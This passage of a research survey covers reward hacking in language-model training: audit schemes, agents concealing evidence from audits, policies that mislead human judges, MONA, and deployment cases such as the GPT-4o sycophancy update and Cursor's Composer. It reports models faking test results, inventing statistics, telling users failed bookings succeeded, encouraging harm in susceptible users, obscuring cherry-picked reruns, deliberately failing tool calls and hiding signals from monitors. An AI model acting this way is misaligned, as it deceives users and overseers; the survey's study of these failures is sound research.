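The reflected penalty pushes the policy away from cheating exactly as hard as the unaudited reward would have pushed it towards cheating. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the figures for the cheats to +1.68 and −1.68, which are still equal and opposite.

In training, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46.4% when programs caught cheating got a reward of 0.5, but reduced it to 0.04% when they got −2.5. With the 0.5 reward, even auditing every passing program left cheating at 1% to 21%. One reason is that a program can solve the problem and also define its own tests. It passes the audit because its solution is correct, and its full reward reinforces the habit of defining tests, which leads to cheating on harder problems.

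### Checking where cheating pays most

Under the reflected penalty, everything depended on which programs got the audits. In a group of K rollouts where k pass, each passing rollout has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

If only one program in a group of 16 passes, it gets an advantage of 3.75. If four pass, each gets 1.68, and if twelve pass, each gets 0.56. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an undetected cheat therefore changes the policy most when few other rollouts pass.

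So Li and colleagues sorted the groups by number of passes and audited whole groups, fewest passes first, until they had checked a third of all passing programs. They compared this with random selection, using the same penalty and auditing the same share of passing programs, in three runs of 40 steps each.

| What got the audits | Cheating in the last ten steps | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|
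| Nothing | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single programs at random | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | about 2,580 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | about 1,350 |

Targeting ended the cheating within about ten steps. It needed half as many audits because the budget is a share of the passing programs, and fewer programs passed once the cheats disappeared. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted audits caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers chose whole groups at random.

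The method fails if too few programs are checked. Checking a fifth of the passing programs worked in both runs, but when only a tenth were checked, the cheating rate ended at 40% and 45%. This fits Moya and colleagues' condition that the correction must outweigh the pull towards errors. Li and colleagues used the condition to forecast whether cheating would die out. Before training, they added up the advantages of all cheats, caught and uncaught, on about 1,000 prompts, and predicted that cheating would die out if the total was negative. The forecast was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded it in advance.

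The specific correction that Moya and colleagues propose did less well. It leaves the ordinary reward unchanged and adds a separate push away from the errors that audits find. In their own language model experiment, this lowered errors and raised correctness. When Li and colleagues tried it on a second coding task, cheating rose to 64.8%. They had to adapt the method because the original version collapsed the policy in a single step, so the adaptation may have caused the failure.

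Open-ended work has no count of passing rollouts, so a developer could instead look for groups in which one or two answers score far above the rest, since those answers have the largest advantages. None of these experiments tested this. An answer to the accountant that stands out may also be the best one, in which case the audit would only confirm that it is.

### Why random audits worked in one study and failed in the other

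The two papers seem to contradict each other on random audits, but they set their penalties differently. In the coding study, a cheat facing a one-in-three chance of an audit can expect a reward of

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = 1.5$$

An honest failure gets 0.5, so cheating still scores higher on average than failing honestly. At this rate, random audits would make cheating the worse choice only if the penalty were below −5.5. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as audits became rarer, so in their experiment extra inflation never produced a net gain on average.

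Li and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. In their second task, passing answers earned a reward of 1.2 and failing answers earned 0.2. They audited 28% of passing answers at random and gave each caught cheat a reward of −5.94, so that the expected reward for cheating was −0.8. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs.

Those runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and neither did Wang and colleagues. When Li and colleagues added the division, cheating stayed at 19%. A very low reward increases the standard deviation as well as the reward's distance from the group's mean, so in a group of eight no advantage can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. Suppose a group of eight contains four cheating outputs and four honest failures, and the audit catches one of the cheating outputs. That output gets an advantage of −2.42, but its penalty lowers the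 mean so much that the other three get +0.59 each, which reinforces cheating.

The two studies also had different goals for auditing. Random audits in the first study cut the unsupported share of the gain from 41% to between 11% and 21%, a useful improvement but far from the second study's goal of near-zero cheating. Cheating was also already common at the start of the second study.

In both papers, large, rare penalties had a drawback. On problems held out from training, policies trained with the scaled-up penalty were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained with low-pass groups first. Policies trained with a full audit were within about two points of the low-pass method, so the loss probably came from the noise of a few large penalties rather than from punishing cheats.

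Li and colleagues tested models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps at a time, so cheating might return in longer training. Their audits were also exact and needed few resources in practice. An audit that missed some kinds of cheating would push the policy towards them, just as a flawed judge does.

### When the policy can hide the evidence

An engineer who audits the database migration may depend on logs that the agent could have altered. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyze this problem with an economic model. People can lose only so much, which limits how far a larger fine can replace more inspections. A developer writes an AI agent's objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. Rare random audits can then deter every kind of agent in the model, if three conditions hold:

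- The evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

If an agent gains more by cheating than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty and no audit rate will deter every kind of agent. More auditing can make the remaining violations harder to find, because agents that still cheat put more effort into hiding it. For the migration, the company could keep the logs where the agent can't write to them. It could also give some credit for stopping and reporting a problem, which makes cheating less attractive by comparison.

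Rare, severe audits look better in theory than in the training results. The theoretical agent understands the rules and chooses its best response, whereas a policy in training learns about a penalty mainly by receiving it. If only 2% of rollouts are audited, most exploits go unpunished, and the few that are punished produce the noisy updates that Wang and colleagues observed. The theory fits a capable agent that has read about its own evaluation better than it fits a small model in its first few hundred updates. Even then, Gans and Holden warn that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable if the agent can learn which rollouts will be checked.

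### What human audits would cost

Both training experiments audited outputs automatically, using either larger reward models or full sets of tests. For the accountant's question, a person would probably do the trusted check.

The runs by Wang and colleagues used 512 rollouts at each of 600 steps, or 307,200 in total. Auditing 5% of them takes 15,360 checks. At ten minutes each, that is 2,560 hours of reading:

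| Rollouts audited | Checks | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,144 | 1,024 |
| 5% | 15,360 | 2,560 |
| 20% | 61,440 | 10,240 |

At $50 an hour, the 5% program would cost $128,000. A large developer could afford that for an important run, but not for every pilot and repeat. The original experiment needed three runs for each setting. The improvement at the 5% rate was about four percentage points.

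Speed is a bigger problem. Each run took about eight hours of computing, so around 320 people would have to read at the same time to keep up. Ten full-time readers would need more than six weeks per run, and training would have to pause at every step until they gave their verdicts. Developers could continue training and apply the verdicts later, but the policy would have changed by then, as it does with other delayed outcomes.

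Auditing low-pass groups first would not necessarily take less work. The coding runs needed about 1,350 audits for only 40 steps, or 225 hours at ten minutes each. The number of audits never falls to zero, because the method keeps checking a third of the honest passes after the cheating has stopped. At the same rate, 600 steps would take about 20,000 audits. A developer might use the method for a short period when cheating appears, then switch to a few random checks, though Li and colleagues didn't test whether the cheating would return.

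Ten minutes might be enough to check a reply to the accountant, but not a research report or a migration with hundreds of tool calls. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR into agents that had broken out of a test environment. The material included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments from the agents' message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on computing to have AI read it, and its investigators then had to ask whether they could trust the AI's findings.

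When a person replaces an automatic audit, severe fines magnify the auditor's mistakes as well as the policy's. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, an auditor who scores an answer 0.1 too low reduces the reward of a rollout above the tolerance by 0.1 × (1 + F), which is 0.6 with F = 5 and 5.1 with F = 50. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), many of the 36 people supervising coding agents missed hidden defects. The risk of such errors is a further reason to prefer mild fines for human audits, and to measure the auditors' reliability before using their verdicts in the reward.

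## Studies with human judges

The cost estimates for human audits assumed the auditor's verdict was correct. In experiments, however, people have often approved wrong work, and even physicians grading medical answers disagree with one another in more than a fifth of cases.

### Evaluators with a few minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained for human approval. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments.

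The policies trained on stand-ins for live human ratings. For the reading questions, the reward came from a judge that had learned from people's ratings, in one version from the same reading task and in the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had found that students usually tried two or three simple tests per program.

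Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
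|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. When the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people mistook the remaining wrong answers for correct ones far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

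On the reading task, the trained policy's false evidence became more convincing. In one case the policy made up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

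The programming result is weaker evidence of persuasion than the paper's title suggests. The students relied on simple tests of the kind the policy had trained to pass, so the result shows the danger of an overseer with a predictable method. The reading results are better evidence of persuasion. The ratings behind the first row came from people with no time limit, so giving raters more time when collecting the training data did not prevent the problem.

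Liang and colleagues later found something similar with their shopping assistant, which people rated highly until they learned how their purchase had turned out. The models in both studies were small, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the evaluators on the reading task at least had the relevant passage, whereas someone with three minutes to judge the advice to the accountant would have to look up how long the nursing course takes.

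### How far physicians agree

Experts should do better, though they don't always agree on what a good answer is. HealthBench, the medical test used in several earlier experiments, includes about 61,000 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders.

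The physicians disagreed often, considering that they marked 77% of criteria as met. Two graders who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians' knowledge removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

If every criterion has a true answer and each physician gets it wrong independently at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 22.5% means that each physician is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. But the physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones, so extra graders would probably help less than this. Borderline comparisons are also common in training, because the rollouts in a group all come from the same policy.

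Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. This is fairly good for training, because unrelated errors partly cancel in a large batch, as Wilson and colleagues found. But a disagreement rate can't reveal shared mistakes like those Wen and colleagues found.

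Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, graders disagreed 28.0% of the time. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. A developer who wants consistent grades for career advice might therefore start by adding the accountant's savings and family situation to the question. This would not solve the problem, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

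In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers to 250 Chinese medical cases. Agreement was substantial but uneven. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. GPT-4o-mini had the same difficulty in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Criteria that require an explicit statement might therefore make both human and model graders more reliable.

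According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both figures between 55% and 75%. The model could still be a worse anchor than physicians, because a policy could learn to exploit the model's consistent mistakes.

### Making expert grades go further

DeepSeek used expert grades to train a grader for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). In the first stage, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the verifier's prediction.

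This reward has a loophole. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case. A verifier that objected to a perfectly valid step, but also predicted 0.5, would earn full reward. So the experts graded a set of the verifier's written analyses too, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the objections were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

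$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so that a correct score with invented objections earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that rise, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's scores, so this is a proxy score.

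The policy then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and also assess that proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. With correct formatting and well-founded objections, the possible rewards include:

| Proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
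| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The policy therefore gets some credit for admitting failure, though much less than for a complete proof.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of several checks decides whether the objection is valid.
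3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a valid objection, it gets 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This works because checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. If twenty analyses each have a 10% chance of finding an error, at least one will find it 88% of the time, as long as their misses are independent. If the verifier can't detect that kind of error, every analysis will miss it and the flawed proof will get full marks. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

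The best evidence for the method comes from experts who graded the finished model's proofs. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the proofs earned 118 of 120 points, while the highest human score was 90. The model also fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results required a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. The verifier's approval was therefore still evidence that a proof was correct after a policy had trained against it, unlike the approval of the process judges that Tiwari and colleagues tested.

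A mathematician can usually confirm an error once someone points it out. A meta-verifier could learn to do the same for some objections to the water-pipe report, such as that the cost estimate leaves out labor. But if a verifier objects that the report gives too little weight to disruption, two engineers might disagree about whether the objection is valid, and the meta-verifier would have no clear standard to learn.

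### Judging research

Both kinds of objection apply to research, and experts take a long time to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

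Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. One reviewer pointed out that a few failed attempts to find a signal don't show that no signal exists.

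These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But blind review also has problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so random decisions would have rejected about three quarters of the accepted papers the second time. The committees did better than chance, but a single acceptance was still unreliable.

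The agents also got reviews from AI models while they worked. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the authors' objections. But it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply rewards for training. They couldn't tell whether this one was reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers. A simple test would be to have it review the human authors' papers too.

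A second experiment had a measurable result, but people still had to correct it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

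Both models' write-ups claimed more than this. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If chance alone makes runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. The transcripts show that both models recognized this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that those methods had little effect or came from existing work.

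An automatic reward based on the reported scores would have reinforced this behavior. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, searched their agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. This may be partly because their agents had no single number to raise, but the models and tasks also differed. In both studies, reviewers needed the logs as well as the write-up to establish what the agents had done.

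This kind of judging is too slow for ordinary training. The in-depth reviews took days, which limited Kirgis and colleagues to two papers. Epoch AI, which ran the second experiment, has also tested models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models averaged 65% and note that such evaluations take more work than most standard benchmarks. Expert judgments of whole projects are better suited to testing a faster judge than to supplying every reward.

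### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Some safety researchers prefer human judgment even when outcomes can be checked. They argue that developers should reward steps that people understand and approve of, because training on outcomes can teach strategies that nobody understands.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organization Ought (2022), argued that developers should break long tasks into steps that make sense to people and supervise each step directly. People already trust some systems because they understand how they work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A business adviser trained with step-by-step supervision would learn to recommend decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, instead of decisions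 that turned out to be profitable.

They argue that supervising steps works for questions whose outcomes arrive too late, such as the effects of a policy over decades, and that it gives a system no outcome measure to manipulate. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI similarly suggested that step-by-step supervision might make models both more capable and safer, but noted that nobody knew whether the paper's results would hold outside mathematics.

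Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. MONA credits an action only with

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. That rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on the final answer. Unlike potential-based rewards, MONA changes the best policy on purpose.

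Suppose the migration agent's final reward is the share of old records that match the new database. At call 40, it could delete the old records that are hardest to migrate, which would raise its score at call 300. Ordinary training would reinforce the deletion because of the later reward. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which an agent could cheat by combining several steps:

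- In the first, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer.
- In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the "right" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly, and a monitor didn't notice.
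- In the third, a simple simulated agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the block go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in a second block.

MONA prevented the cheating in all three while using the same rewards. On the programming task, the MONA model scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary model but did better on high-quality tests kept out of training. In the loan task, changing only the applicant's nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

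The cheating came back when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the decision-maker judged each rewritten application, and the model again learned to convey nationality. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against showing raters what an action leads to, whereas Liang and colleagues found that simulated outcomes made an assistant more honest. The two results concern different problems. Seeing the outcome helps a rater detect a lie in a single conversation, but over many steps it can lead the rater to reward a plan they don't understand.

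### What an overseer can judge in advance

The main objection to MONA is that it limits a policy to plans whose value the overseer can recognize beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would have discouraged it. Go has an exact rule for winning, so learning from outcomes was safe there. In open-ended work, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring.

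People can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have come up with, so the limit is looser than it first appears. Developers could also use a research team or a prediction market as the judge. But traders in the market might notice the hidden nationality in the loan task, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how serious this gap could be, since a policy can argue persuasively for a wrong answer in a single step. The accountant's question also involves only one step. If the policy gives one reply and receives one rating, MONA has no later rewards to remove and is the same as ordinary training on approval.

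Having people judge every call in the migration would take too long. If the agent makes 300 calls and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, judging a single rollout takes two and a half hours. Developers would have to use a model as the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their language-model experiments. Those experiments show that removing later rewards can prevent some cheating, but because a model did the judging, they don't show how well people would do at approving steps.

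Approval can also favor steps that look useful over steps that finish the job, as the turn scores did in the trailer-editing runs by Zhao and colleagues. Ought acknowledged the broader problem of competing with systems trained as a whole on their results. Such training can almost always improve any one metric, and in computer vision and language processing, these systems have replaced more structured ones.

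In the two research projects, step-by-step approval might have caught the agents' use of hand-picked data days before there was a finished paper to reject. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, so they would probably have approved those steps, but they would probably have objected when the agents turned to hand-picked data.

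## User reactions and other evidence from deployed systems

Experts can grade only a few projects, but users of a popular product react to its outputs all day at no extra cost. If the accountant gives the policy's advice a thumbs-up, the company has a human verdict within seconds. But the accountant doesn't yet know whether the advice was right, and the policy can influence the verdict by being agreeable.

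### How products turn behavior into reward

Companies record several kinds of reaction, and each can have a cause other than good work:

| Signal | How soon it arrives | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts a code suggestion | Seconds | The user didn't read it |
| User gives a thumbs-up or heart | Seconds to minutes | Flattery or a friendly tone |
| User sends another message | Within 10 minutes | The first answer was incomplete |
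| Edit stays in the code | Often within an hour | Nobody has noticed the fault |
| User comes back | 8–14 days after first use | Habit |

What the model learns depends on how acceptance and rejection are defined. In an open-source example, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a good suggestion, the model therefore learns that it was bad. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a metric that counts the characters users accept and keep, so it excludes suggestions they accept and then delete.

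The company behind the code editor Cursor explains how it turns acceptance into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose it should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion can then earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

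$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release each new version and collect data from it, so the policy learns from reactions to its own recent behavior.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

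### When users reward a lie

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy might learn from user reactions before companies had reported much about it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations after each round of training.

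In one task, the policy tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool correctly reported an error that the user couldn't see. The reward came only from the user, and users tended to react badly when the policy mentioned the error. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful behavior, such as drug use, and some gave positive feedback when it encouraged the behavior. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

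As a simplified example, suppose encouragement pleases only the susceptible 2% of users and sound advice pleases only the other 98%. Encouraging everyone gets 2% approval, giving everyone sound advice gets 98%, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 100%. Training on approval therefore still favors harming the 2%. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

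Standard tests often showed no substantial increase in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or toxicity. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They also had a language model write hints of gullibility into the susceptible users' backgrounds, and real users may be harder to tell apart. The simulated users rewarded agreement directly, while the judges in the audit experiments by Wang and colleagues only failed to penalize it, which may explain why sycophancy grew in this experiment but not in theirs.

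### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives more detail about the model update. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

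A weighted reward can change direction suddenly in this way. Suppose flattery raises the user-feedback score by 0.6 and lowers the primary score by 0.2. If user feedback has weight w and the primary score has weight 1 − w, flattery pays when

$$0.6w > 0.2(1-w)$$

That is true for any w above 25%. Training would discourage flattery at 20% and encourage it at 30%. Two changes that each look safe could therefore cause the problem together. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

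Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

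The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers, and usage, so they partly repeated a signal the policy had trained on. A flattering answer could do well in both training and testing, much as the fake refusals fooled both judges in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the test results.

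The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
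- let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

The last of these is the hardest to put into practice because long-term satisfaction takes months to measure. The accounts also leave the cause uncertain, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account describes training the same update without the thumbs signal.

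### A live test with a baseline

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight these predictions had, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

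The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, compared with a weight of zero. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so if each version answered just a million prompts, the zero-weight version would receive around 1,000 hearts. The version with a weight of 0.3 would receive about 280 more, which is about six times the difference that chance would typically produce. The version with a weight of 0.1 would receive about 97 more, only twice the typical chance difference.

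The models became more cheerful, and their scores from the helpfulness judge fell as the weight on hearts increased. When the researchers set that weight too high, the policy added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the judge that predicted hearts had probably learned to associate them with goodbyes. That judge also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward. The researchers relied on the safety judge to counter this.

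They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. But raising a rate of 0.1% by 28% adds only 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused people to return, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The live test therefore shows that training produced more hearts, but it provides almost no evidence about whether users were better off.

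User reactions had a smaller role in another Meta product, which lets people chat with AI characters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) found them noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. They tried predicting five user reactions and kept two, whether a user continues the conversation and whether they give a thumbs-up, but used these only to select training examples. Seven of the eight released models increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests, with one measure rising by up to 19.4%.

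The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so their rankings were not an independent check on whether engagement was good for users. Seven days may also be too short, as one month was in the Facebook clickbait test. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) offers a partial remedy by predicting several behaviors over several periods instead of one reaction. Developers could then notice hearts rising while return visits fell, and penalize whichever behavior revealed the hack.

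### How a coding agent avoided bad feedback

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can test and release a new version as often as every five hours, and they describe two cases of reward hacking.

When training its Composer model, Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail the task. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

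Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor saw in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

In both cases the policy avoided evaluation instead of earning a better one. An adviser trained on users' ratings could do the same by asking the accountant question after question and never recommending anything.

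In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users by itself. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

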